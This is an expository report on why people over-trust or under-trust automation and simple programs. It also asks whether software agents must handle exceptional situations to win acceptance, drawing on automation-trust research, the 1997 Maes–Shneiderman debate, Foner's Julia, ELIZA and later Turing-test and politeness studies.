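# Over-trust in simple computer systems, and whether agents must cope with more than ordinary situations

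## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

People handed work to automatic machinery long before anyone called a program intelligent. Autopilots steer aircraft, accounting packages total a shop's takings, and software now books journeys and writes other software. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on such systems, opens with three examples. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

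Two claims concern cases like these. The over-trust claim is that people trust computers more than the computers' performance warrants, even when the program is simple. A simple program here means a non-intelligent system, one that follows fixed rules without understanding its task, such as an accounting package or a chatbot that picks its replies by keyword. The robustness claim is that an agent must cope with situations harder than its usual ones to win acceptance. An agent is software or a robot that carries out a task for someone and takes some of the steps without an instruction for each, and acceptance means people's willingness to use it or let it act.

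The two claims are in some tension, though someone wary of computers might well make both. If people already trust machines too readily, it is odd to expect them to accept only an unusually capable one.

### Trust, and acting on it

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use "agent" in a wider sense that covers other people as well as automation. The question of trust does not arise if nothing is uncertain or the person has nothing to lose.

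Some earlier researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others the state of being at risk once one has acted. Lee and See distinguish these with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, while reliance, which is acting on what a system reports or does, is a behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. A tenant on the twentieth floor relies every morning on a lift that he distrusts.

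Work on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, also distinguishes reliance from trust. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as something a user does, either accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision she should have kept. They note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An observer who sees somebody follow a computer's advice therefore needs further evidence before calling that reliance trust.

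The usual terms for faulty reliance on automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Use is an operator's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without regard to how this affects the people who work with it. Abuse can cause misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may stem from a designer's or manager's decision.

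False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 inspections, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the inspections where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 inspections it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. An operator who stops listening is right that any one alarm is probably false. Whether he is still making a mistake depends on how much harm the one missed fault would do.

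### Why over-trust needs a measure of performance

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. The diagonal line represents perfect calibration. Over-trust is the area above the line, where trust exceeds capability and tends to produce misuse. Lee and See call the area below the line distrust, but this report calls it under-trust. It tends to produce disuse.

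Trust can also fail to match capability in subtler ways. It has poor resolution when large differences in capability change it only slightly, so that a person trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one. It has low specificity when a person trusts the system as a whole, regardless of which function is running or what the circumstances are. Lee and See also count it as low specificity when a person doesn't adjust their trust as the situation changes the system's capability. Someone whose trust is right on average may fail to make that adjustment and so over-trust the system when its capability falls.

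Trust can also change when a system's performance does not. People respond to warnings more slowly after they have experienced false alarms, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. Wording matters too. A program that tells users what they "should definitely" do tends to appeal to dominant people, and a more tentative one to submissive people. None of this requires the program to be intelligent, which is part of why over-trust in very simple systems is at least plausible.

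Such findings make over-trust plausible at most. Over-trust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, so establishing it requires evidence of both the trust and the reliability. A person who accepts every answer from a working pocket calculator trusts it about as much as anyone can, but does not over-trust it, because the answers are right.

Bad outcomes do not prove over-trust either. Suppose a decision aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a user would get 75 right alone. If she cannot tell its good advice from its bad, her best policy is to follow it every time, which produces ten errors. An investigator who looks only at those ten cases will see that she followed the aid into a mistake each time, and may well diagnose over-trust. If he looked at all 100, he would find her reliance on it sensible.

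Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, build the comparison into their definitions. Relying on an aid is misuse only when ignoring it would have served the person better, and ignoring it is disuse only when relying on it would have. They describe an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer routine gave its verdict first, and its accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 per cent depending on the student's group. The experimenters knew which verdicts were wrong, so they could count two kinds of error separately:

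- P(student errs | aid wrong) = 0.27
- P(student errs | aid right) = 0.13

Dzindolet and colleagues use the first probability to measure misuse and the second to measure disuse, and conclude that misuse was more common at every level of accuracy. Some of the 27 per cent may be mistakes that the students would have made without the aid, so a stricter test would subtract the error rate of people judging the same photographs alone.

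In companion studies, the students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. Afterwards they chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count towards a small prize. Even among those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. This is disuse, though in one of these experiments only 23 per cent of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Much the same task therefore produced too much reliance in one arrangement and too little in another. The claim that people always over-trust machines seems hard to defend given these results. It has to be narrowed to which error is more common, with which systems, and under what conditions.

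Outside the laboratory, the measure of performance is often missing. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and failures, and counted only the cases on which all three agreed. Incidents in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking made up a sustained share of the total between 2015 and 2025. This is decent evidence that unchecked reliance does harm, but weak evidence about how common over-trust is, because the database leaves out cases in which someone failed to check and the system was right.

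Another problem, with no obvious remedy, is that some of a machine's answers are hard to check. In medicine or programming, someone can eventually find out whether the answer was correct. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements have no such clear benchmark, which makes over-reliance harder to detect there and possibly more consequential.

### Harder situations, and what happens in them

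A system's ordinary range consists of the situations that it meets in its usual work and that its makers designed and tested it for. For a lift, that means a load under the limit, a steady power supply and nothing caught in the doors. An exceptional situation is one outside that range, either rarer or more complex, such as a power cut or a fire in the building. In the robustness claim, a system is robust if it performs acceptably in both ordinary and exceptional situations.

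By that standard the average lift is not very robust, because it cannot take passengers to their floors in a power cut. It does have a fallback, which is what happens when a system cannot handle a situation. The brakes hold the car in place, and an alarm button connects the passengers to a person.

People use lifts all day even though a lift stops working in a power cut. A defender of the robustness claim could reply that a lift is hardly an agent, or that stopping safely is a way of handling a power cut. But if a safe stop counts as robustness, almost any well-built machine is robust, and the claim loses most of its content. It is better to ask separately whether each system could do its task in the exceptional situation and, if it could not, what it did instead.

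Stopping is a good fallback for a lift because a stationary lift is safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers have to hand control to a person. That fallback works only if the person is paying attention. The crew were the fallback aboard the *Royal Majesty*, and they did nothing for 24 hours.

### Will not, or should not

The word "must" in the robustness claim is ambiguous. The factual reading is that people will not accept a fragile agent, meaning one that performs well in its ordinary range and badly outside it. Examples of fragile agents that people adopted and kept using would refute this. The normative reading is that people should not accept a fragile agent, even if they do. Evidence that users are satisfied would not refute the normative reading, since they may be mistaken about what they are using.

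The normative reading depends on how much harm failures do, which an average success rate can hide. If an agent does 990 ordinary jobs and 10 exceptional ones, and succeeds in 99 per cent of the ordinary jobs and 20 per cent of the exceptional ones, its overall success rate is about 98 per cent. If an ordinary failure wastes one hour and an exceptional failure wastes a hundred, the ordinary failures waste about 10 hours and the exceptional ones waste 800. If an exceptional failure also wastes only one hour, that 800 falls to 8. These figures are invented, but they show why the normative reading is much stronger for agents whose exceptional failures are serious than for agents such as film recommenders, whose failures do little harm.

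Lee and See offer some support for the factual reading. They argue that trust based on rules about normal operation can collapse in abnormal situations because the assurances behind it no longer apply. Their evidence comes from dealings between people, where trust fell substantially after binding contracts were removed, and they suggest only that something similar may occur with automation. Even if it does, people would have accepted the fragile agent before the exceptional situation arose and dropped it only afterwards, so the factual reading could be true about continued use but false about adoption.

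### What over-trust does to the robustness claim

Suppose the over-trust claim is true. People then overestimate an agent's performance, and they rely partly on that estimate when deciding whether to let it act. A user who has met mostly ordinary situations has little direct evidence of how the agent handles others, and may assume it handles them equally well. A fragile agent then looks robust to her, and she accepts it. This weakens the factual reading, because a user can sincerely insist on robustness and still end up with a fragile agent if she compares her estimate, rather than its actual performance, with her standard.

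Over-trust weakens the factual reading only if people overrate what the agent will do in exceptional situations in particular. It could instead lie wholly inside the ordinary range, as when somebody believes a ledger program that gets its sums wrong every week. There is some reason to think that people might overrate agents in exceptional situations. Bonnie Muir, whom Dzindolet and colleagues describe as one of the first researchers to concentrate on trust in automation, hypothesised that people find a system trustworthy partly because it inspires faith that it will behave as expected in unknown situations. Lee and See cite later work by Muir and Moray in which faith was important early in people's dealings with a system, before dependability and predictability. Faith that comes before experience cannot be based on the system's record, but it could still be correct, so each claim of over-trust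 has to be checked against measured performance.

The same supposition strengthens the normative reading. Users with well-calibrated trust could manage with a fragile agent, because they would keep it to ordinary situations, watch for signs of trouble and take over in time. Over-trusting users are less likely to watch, and experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information, offer evidence on how much less. If users are not cautious, either the maker has to build in robustness or an authority has to require it.

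This does not prove that every agent ought to be robust. A fallback that works without the user's vigilance, like the lift's brakes, may protect people just as well and cost far less. Better information might also help people judge how much to trust an agent. A strict robustness requirement keeps useful agents away from people who would have used them sensibly.

If people in fact under-trust computers, they would demand more of an agent than a good record in ordinary situations, perhaps more than they have reason to. That would make the factual reading more plausible. It would also weaken the case for imposing robustness on their behalf, because they would already be cautious. Actual cases can show whether people trusted a system more than its measured performance justified, whether their acceptance of it depended on how it coped outside its ordinary range, and what happened when it could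 not cope.

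## The 1997 debate over handing tasks to software agents

In 1997 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman, head of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, debated whether people should operate their software directly or delegate tasks to it. Maes argued for software agents, and Shneiderman for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. They debated in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and again in March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction. Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), in the magazine *interactions*, gives excerpts from the debates. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medicine, each had to say how well such software must perform when mistakes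 are serious.

### Control, understanding and responsibility

Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that is tailored to its user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does something else and adapts as the user's interests change. Her group had built one such system, an electronic marketplace called Kasbah, and tested it with 200 people. Someone selling a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months, and the agent would then bargain with buyers.

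Maes argued that overloaded users have to delegate, and that more sliders and buttons would not change that. Twenty years earlier, a typical user was a professional who had put every file on the machine herself. By 1997, untrained people were using computers for more and more tasks, and they faced a World Wide Web that changed constantly and had no overall structure.

Shneiderman showed the audience what people can do when they see the data themselves. One display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. Some unexpected lines on the screen looked like a bug but turned out to be young people arrested in drug raids, whose plans had all been made at the same time. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person would see. This is a serious point about exceptional situations, because a person may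 notice something that no designer thought to look for. But a display helps only when someone is looking at it, and Maes wanted agents to work when nobody was watching.

Maes and Shneiderman were closer on control than the debate's title suggests. Maes compared using an agent to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner gives up control over the details and doesn't mind if the job is done more or less satisfactorily. But she also said that users must never feel out of control and must be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight. A car engine adjusts to temperature and fuel mixture, and this doesn't bother the driver because pressing the pedal still has the effect she expects.

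Both also tied trust to understanding. Maes said that people can work with an agent only if they understand and trust it, which includes knowing its limitations. Shneiderman said that people come to trust predictable interfaces, and joked that he might have written her slide on the subject. Designers have found this hard to achieve. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) tested commercial agents with real users and still found usability barriers to effective delegation and oversight.

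They differed more over responsibility, which Shneiderman called the central issue. He complained that the popular press treated computers as responsible for failures that programmers or operators cause, and he thought that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encouraged this. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but thought agents were no different from other software in this respect. Her written statement in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller's *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997) had sounded more relaxed, because she expected people to stop taking responsibility for every move the computer makes.

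The two statements are compatible, since an employer can be responsible for the result of a job without approving each step. Still, it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for something she could not have foreseen. If users are to be responsible for what agents do in unusual situations, they need either an agent that can handle those situations or some idea of how it will fail.

An accident at the debate illustrated the problem. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While she spoke, Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with that camera, and almost all came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a small central area, and he had unknowingly aimed it at a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not instructing him, and thought Wexelblat and the manufacturer might also be partly to blame.

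### Errors that cost little

When asked about cockpits and medicine, Maes said that she worked on a different kind of task. She thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing, so she had chosen applications in which an error does little harm. If an agent suggests the wrong Web page, "it is not a big deal". A very large number of tasks are like this, and an agent can be very useful for them without always being right.

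The argument from cheap errors can be put in a formula. Suppose a correct action saves the user *b*, a wrong one costs her *c*, and the agent is correct with probability *p*. The agent is worth having if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The accuracy an agent needs clearly varies widely with the task. To use invented figures, if a good Web page saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes ten seconds, an agent that finds pages is worth having even if it is right only 2 per cent of the time. An agent that books flights has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time if a correct booking saves half an hour and a wrong one loses the equivalent of ten hours' work.

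This is a good argument against requiring accuracy. It is an argument against requiring robustness only if errors in exceptional situations also do little harm. Kasbah shows one way to limit that harm. However strangely the market behaves, an agent that obeys a $9 limit cannot sell a $12 CD for less than $9, so the user knows the most she can lose on the price. The limit doesn't make the agent better at handling a strange market, but it makes that ability less necessary. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, later turned this into a rule for designers. According to *AI-Guided Learning* (2026), one of his principles for systems in which people and software share the initiative is to minimise the harm done by poor guesses.

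Even when an error does little harm, somebody has to notice it in time to prevent more. Each of Wexelblat's blurred photographs was a small loss, but he kept taking them because he didn't know they were blurred. The debate was over by the time Shneiderman looked through the slides.

Four years earlier, Leonard Foner (1993), also at the MIT Media Laboratory, had argued in *What's An Agent, Anyway?* that anyone who delegates a task has to balance the risk of a mistake against their trust that the agent will get it right. People can trust an agent a good deal in a game, but he suggested they might think twice about letting one operate the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

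Foner's main example was Julia, a program by Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University that moved through text-based virtual worlds, carrying messages and giving other players directions. Julia often failed to detect that someone had addressed it, or misinterpreted a remark and gave an absurd reply, but neither mistake did much harm. False directions would have been worse, but Foner had never known Julia to give wrong information, except when it was slightly out of date. At worst, it reported that its map was not working.

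Foner also wanted agents to degrade gracefully. If the user and the agent misunderstand each other, or the task is beyond one of them, the agent should still accomplish most of the task instead of none of it. This is a reason for a mild form of robustness, and it again concerns the harm an error does, because a partial failure usually does less harm than a complete one.

An agent that cancels a traveller's old booking and then fails to make the new one leaves her worse off than if it had done nothing. The user also needs to know which part of the task the agent failed to do. Julia's message about its map didn't reliably show this, because Julia gave the same message to a player who asked how it could answer so quickly.

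### Predictability in an emergency

In answer to the question about cockpits, Shneiderman said that operators do best when they can predict what their actions will produce. If they are unsure, they switch the automation off and do what makes sense to them, even when the automation could have helped. He cited evidence from cockpits and nuclear control rooms but named no study. He also said that people in an emergency cannot solve problems and can do only what they have rehearsed. He concluded that designers should keep such systems very simple and test them thoroughly, and that users should train for every emergency.

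That supports predictability rather than the robustness claim. A very capable system would fail Shneiderman's test if its operators could not tell what it would do next, while a crude one might pass if it always sounded an alarm and handed over control, provided the operators had practised taking over.

The two aims can conflict, because each extra rule that helps a machine handle a rare situation is one more behaviour for its operators to learn. Shneiderman's concession about hidden adaptation partly resolves this, since drivers don't need to know how an engine adjusts itself. But when the hidden part fails, the operator may see behaviour she has never seen before, at a critical moment.

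Crews also cannot train for every emergency if some are unforeseen. Predictability helps most in rare but known situations, such as an engine fire. In an unforeseen situation, the crew have no rehearsed response, and the machine's makers have not tested one.

Shneiderman's account also leaves out operators who trust a system too much. The crews of the Airbus A320 and the *Royal Majesty* left their automation running when they should have stepped in. Shneiderman may be right about people who know they are unsure of a system, but an over-trusting operator has no doubts that would lead her to switch it off.

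### Justified doubt and false expectations

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Donald Norman (1997) wrote that people's low confidence in automation "is justified". He thought engineers had a poor record with large, complex systems and that agents would be harder still, because different people would build them separately and the agents would interfere with each other. People were also slow to trust automation. Drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and transmission, and Norman said that he, like most passengers, would not fly in a plane without a pilot.

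Yet in the same essay he warned that people would expect too much of agents. People assume that a program understands language if it recognises spoken words, and they expect human intelligence from it if its makers give it a human face and a friendly name.

These views are consistent, because a person can distrust automation in general and still overrate the particular program she is using. For example, she might refuse to board a pilotless plane but assume that a talking travel program understands why she needs to be home by Friday. Norman therefore gives a plausible explanation of how over-trust arises, but does not measure how often this happens or whether it outweighs people's doubts.

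He also gives some support to the factual reading of the robustness claim. He expected acceptance to grow with reliability, and his refusal to fly without a pilot suggests that for dangerous tasks people want more than a good record on ordinary days. But airliners reassured him partly because they carry a spare pilot as a fallback. He similarly proposed that agents should ask before doing anything expensive or unwanted, and that users should be able to trace and undo what agents have done. These measures make errors less harmful and the agent more predictable, but they don't enable it to handle more situations.

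Norman also thought that users who trusted an agent would find full reports annoying and turn them down, though they would still want them available. This is convenient, but it means people are likely to watch an agent less as their trust in it grows.

In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson of Apple uses DowQuest, a news database that accepted questions in plain English, to show what can happen when people expect too much of an imperfect program. DowQuest seemed to understand the questions, but it discarded the common words and searched statistically for the rest. The first list of articles usually included some obviously irrelevant ones, and a few users decided that the system was no good and never tried it again. They missed its best feature, finding more articles like the ones a user had picked out.

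A reader can skip an irrelevant headline in a second or two, so these were minor errors in Maes's sense, but some people still rejected DowQuest because of them. An imperfect agent may be worth using if its errors are minor, yet people may still be unwilling to use it. However, most users carried on, and those who left did so over an ordinary query. DowQuest is therefore evidence that visible mistakes can put people off early, but not that people insist on good performance in exceptional situations.

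### One unbelievable action in ten

Designers of animated characters and other lifelike programs have a further reason to demand consistency. Clark Elliott observed in *Greasing the wheels* (1997) that one unbelievable action in ten is often enough to break the illusion of life and make a user uneasy. The illusion becomes harder to keep up as the character becomes more expressive and conveys more sophisticated information.

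If one slip is enough, a character must be much more reliable in a long encounter than in a short one. If it gets nine actions in ten right, and each action is independent of the others, it has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through twenty without a slip. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a hundred, it must slip no more than about once in a thousand actions.

Foner's material suggests that some people are much harder to disillusion. A player called Barry in the published log spent 13 days flirting with Julia. When he said that he too wanted a child some day, Julia replied with the date and time, and he carried on. The next day he asked other players whether Julia was real. This is one extreme case, but it should be considered alongside Elliott's "often". People had already responded socially to much simpler programs, including ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked its replies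 by keyword.

Another player, Lara, noticed that Julia kept returning to the subject of ice hockey. At first she took Julia for a dull person and began to avoid it. This mistake made the program less useful to her, because she had no reason to ask a dull person for directions. Foner still thought that Julia's human manner helped on balance, because it encouraged people to try questions and so discover what the program could do.

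Believability is thus a strong reason to make an agent robust when its job is to be believable, as with a character in a game, but a weak reason when its job is to sort mail or book flights. If Norman is right about false expectations, an odd remark may even help the user by reminding her that she is dealing with a program.

### Maes and Shneiderman on newer agents

Agents built on language models are now far more capable than Julia or Kasbah, but Shneiderman still objects to the word "agent". In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) calls computers tools, or "supertools", and proposes adding menus, check boxes and sliders to the blank box where people type requests. He thinks this would give users more control and make their responsibility for the results clearer. He includes a reply from Chirag Shah, who studies how people seek information.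 Shah wrote that these systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, because companies deploy them as if they had agency.

Maes is still optimistic about delegating tasks to agents but is now sharply critical of how companies build them. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, a WIRED article from January 2025, Reece Rogers reports her view that "extremely naive" engineers pay too little attention to how people and computers interact. She thought their recklessness could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment in the field. Foner ended *What's an Agent, Anyway?* in 1993 with a similar warning about hype followed by a crash. Maes also said that agents are still easy to trick and, in Rogers's summary, that misplaced confidence leads users to trust answers when they shouldn't.

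She returned to the subject in 2026. Mark Sullivan, in *Rather than simply making machines smarter*, quotes her asking what will happen when people rely on very capable systems every day, for all of their work and life. Her concern about misplaced confidence raises a problem for her 1997 argument. A wrong Web page did little harm because the user could glance at it and move on, but a user who believes a wrong answer and acts on it bears the consequences of that action.

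## ELIZA, the keyword program people confided in

Norman's warning that people expect too much of programs that handle language fits a famous earlier case. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that held typed conversations in English, and some people told it about their private troubles. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained exactly how it worked, hoping that readers who saw the mechanism would stop finding the program magical.

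### How ELIZA produced a reply

A user typed a sentence or two on an electric typewriter and pressed the carriage return twice, and the computer typed its answer on the same machine. ELIZA built its answers from a script, a list of keywords and rules that people could rewrite without changing the program. The published conversation used a script called DOCTOR, which imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, letting the patient lead and often turning her statements back to her.

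ELIZA read the text from left to right and looked up each word in its list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. As it read, it swapped the first and second person, so "my" became "your" and "I" became "you". It kept only the first clause or sentence that contained a keyword and discarded the rest.

If the input contained several keywords, ELIZA worked first on the one with the highest rank. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", a reply built on "I" would merely repeat the sentence back. He ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who speak of everybody often have somebody particular in mind, and the program could then ask who it was. The script therefore contained a little knowledge of people, which Weizenbaum had put there.

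Each keyword had decomposition rules, templates that split a sentence into numbered parts. ELIZA tried them in order until one matched. Each decomposition rule had several reassembly rules, which built a reply from a stock phrase and some of the parts. ELIZA used the reassembly rules in rotation, so it did not repeat one until it had used them all.

In the published conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come, and then "He says I'm depressed much of the time". The printed script shows what happened next:

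1. The only keyword is "I'm", which ELIZA changes to "you're".
2. The rule for that keyword drops everything before "you're" and expands the contraction. This leaves "you are depressed much of the time", which ELIZA passes to the rules for the keyword "I".
3. The first of those rules looks for "you want" or "you need", and fails. The second looks for "you are" followed at some point by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". It fits, and "depressed" becomes part 5.
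4. The first reassembly rule is I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5, so ELIZA types "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED".

The reply sounds sympathetic, but the program ignored the fact that this was the boyfriend's opinion. "He is wrong to say I'm depressed" would have produced the same reply.

When ELIZA found no keyword, it usually typed a stock phrase such as "PLEASE GO ON", but it could also reuse something the user had typed earlier. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, ELIZA stored a reworded copy for later. The woman's last remark is "Bullies", which is not a keyword. ELIZA took the oldest sentence from its store, which she had typed twelve remarks earlier, and produced a question about whether bullies had anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". This is probably the most perceptive-looking line in the conversation, but ELIZA produced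 it because her remark contained no keyword.

### What Weizenbaum saw, and how good the evidence is

Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A year later he wrote about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He told the story again in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

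In the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry compares these accounts with papers in MIT's archives. The secretary is a poor example of delusion, because Weizenbaum wrote in the 1967 account that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". Later writers have often merged her with the unnamed "young lady" of the published conversation. Someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s claims they were the same person, but Berry has not been able to confirm it.

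The published conversation is not an exact transcript either. In a version dated 22 March 1965, the woman says she might learn to get along with her father. In the 1966 version, she says this about her mother, whom the earlier version never mentions. Hand-edited copies show that someone tidied the text before publication, and Berry thinks Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

This casts more doubt on the woman than on the program, whose replies follow from the printed rules. The program can also be checked directly. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running on an emulator.

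There is much less evidence about the users. Weizenbaum's accounts give no count of how many people tried ELIZA or confided in it, and no record of what they believed about it. In 1966 he suggested experiments that could have supplied this information. They would make ELIZA worse in controlled steps to find out when people stopped believing in it, and vary what people heard about it beforehand. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that such research was the purpose of the program, and cites an outline of further experiments that Weizenbaum signed but never published. Weizenbaum did not carry out the experiments. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people made sense of ELIZA's replies but never published the work.

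Weizenbaum was also not a neutral observer, because he already expected people to be taken in. Shrager quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He suggested measuring the author's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. Even so, he may well have described his secretary accurately.

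### Four responses that the story runs together

Popular retellings make the evidence look stronger by treating different responses to ELIZA as one. A user might take the program for a person, believe it understood her, confide in it or rely on its advice, and she could do some of these without the others. IEEE Spectrum, for instance, moves quickly from users who grew attached to ELIZA to the conclusion that simulated intelligence is enough to fool people.

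Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how often people take ELIZA for a person. Each judge exchanged messages with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. Judges chose ELIZA as the human in 11 of 60 games with students and 20 of 73 with people recruited online, or 23 per cent overall. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the judges could usually tell ELIZA from a human, which is what Jones and Bergen had included it to check.

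Even 23 per cent probably overstates how many judges found ELIZA convincing, because judges who couldn't tell still had to pick one. One judge was 87 per cent confident that ELIZA was the human, apparently because the real human was so hostile. But these judges knew that one of the two was a machine, and they had grown up with computers or lived with them for years. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects may have had no idea that a machine could answer them in English, so we can't tell from these figures how many people ELIZA fooled in the 1960s.

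They also show that passing for human has little to do with competence. With only minimal instructions, GPT-4o, a far more capable language model, scored 21 per cent, no better than ELIZA. In an earlier test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22 per cent, slightly more than the best version of GPT-3.5. Mistaking a program for a person need not make anyone trust it more. Foner's player Lara, for example, took Julia for a human being and avoided it because it was dull.

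Believing that a program understands, now called the ELIZA effect, is closer to over-trust. Berry quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who defined the effect in 1995 as a tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols. By that definition, the user always overestimates the program, but she over-trusts it only once she counts on that understanding for something she wants. Weizenbaum pointed out that ELIZA could not draw any conclusion when a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife. A user who expected ELIZA to notice such contradictions, and to help her by doing so, would have trusted it too much.

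People can confide in a program without making either mistake. *It's only a computer* (2014), a paper on clinical interviews by virtual characters, argues that people are less afraid to disclose things to a machine and less concerned about the impression they make. Someone might confide in ELIZA because she knows that nobody is there. The secretary's request fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Weizenbaum's, since she wanted the human listener to leave.

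If she wanted a private place to put her thoughts into words, ELIZA was good enough and she did not over-trust it. But she would have been wrong to assume that nobody could read what she typed. The typewriter put everything on paper, and MIT's archives still hold other ELIZA conversations from 1965. Users could therefore have over-trusted ELIZA with their secrets even if they judged its intelligence correctly.

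The ELIZA story contains almost no evidence of users relying on bad advice, which would be the clearest case of over-trust. DOCTOR mostly asked questions and repeated what users typed, so it gave them little advice to follow. The people who wanted to rely on it were mainly experts who hoped to use it to treat others. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted ELIZA's potential for therapy. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

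Weizenbaum detested the idea of using programs as psychotherapists. He argued in 1976 that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, and that people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom while nobody knows how to make them wise. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people.

For McCarthy, whether people should accept such a program depends on how well it performs, which a clinical trial could measure. Weizenbaum's first argument rules out giving computers some tasks, however well they do them. This goes further than the normative reading of the robustness claim, under which a sufficiently robust program would be acceptable. His second argument is less absolute, because somebody might one day find a way to make computers wise.

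### Are people polite to computers?

Weizenbaum inferred what people believed from how they behaved. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford offered a different explanation, which they called "computers are social actors". They held that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without consciously believing that computers are like people.

Their best-known experiment relied on people's tendency to give a kinder answer when someone asks "How did I do?" than when a third party asks about that person. Heyselaar (2023), who repeated the experiment, describes the procedure in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer presented each of 30 students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, told them they had got eight of the twelve questions right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer on 21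 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten did so on the same computer, ten on an identical one in another room and ten on paper.

The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I", and the students used computers every day. Nass and his colleagues concluded that the response was automatic and that experience would not remove it.

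Politeness of this kind differs from over-trust, since a student could flatter a computer and still ignore everything it had taught her. But it makes trust harder to measure, because users may be too kind when they rate a program through the program itself.

Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average was 5.7 in both. She concluded that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. She also mentioned other possible explanations, such as that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected.

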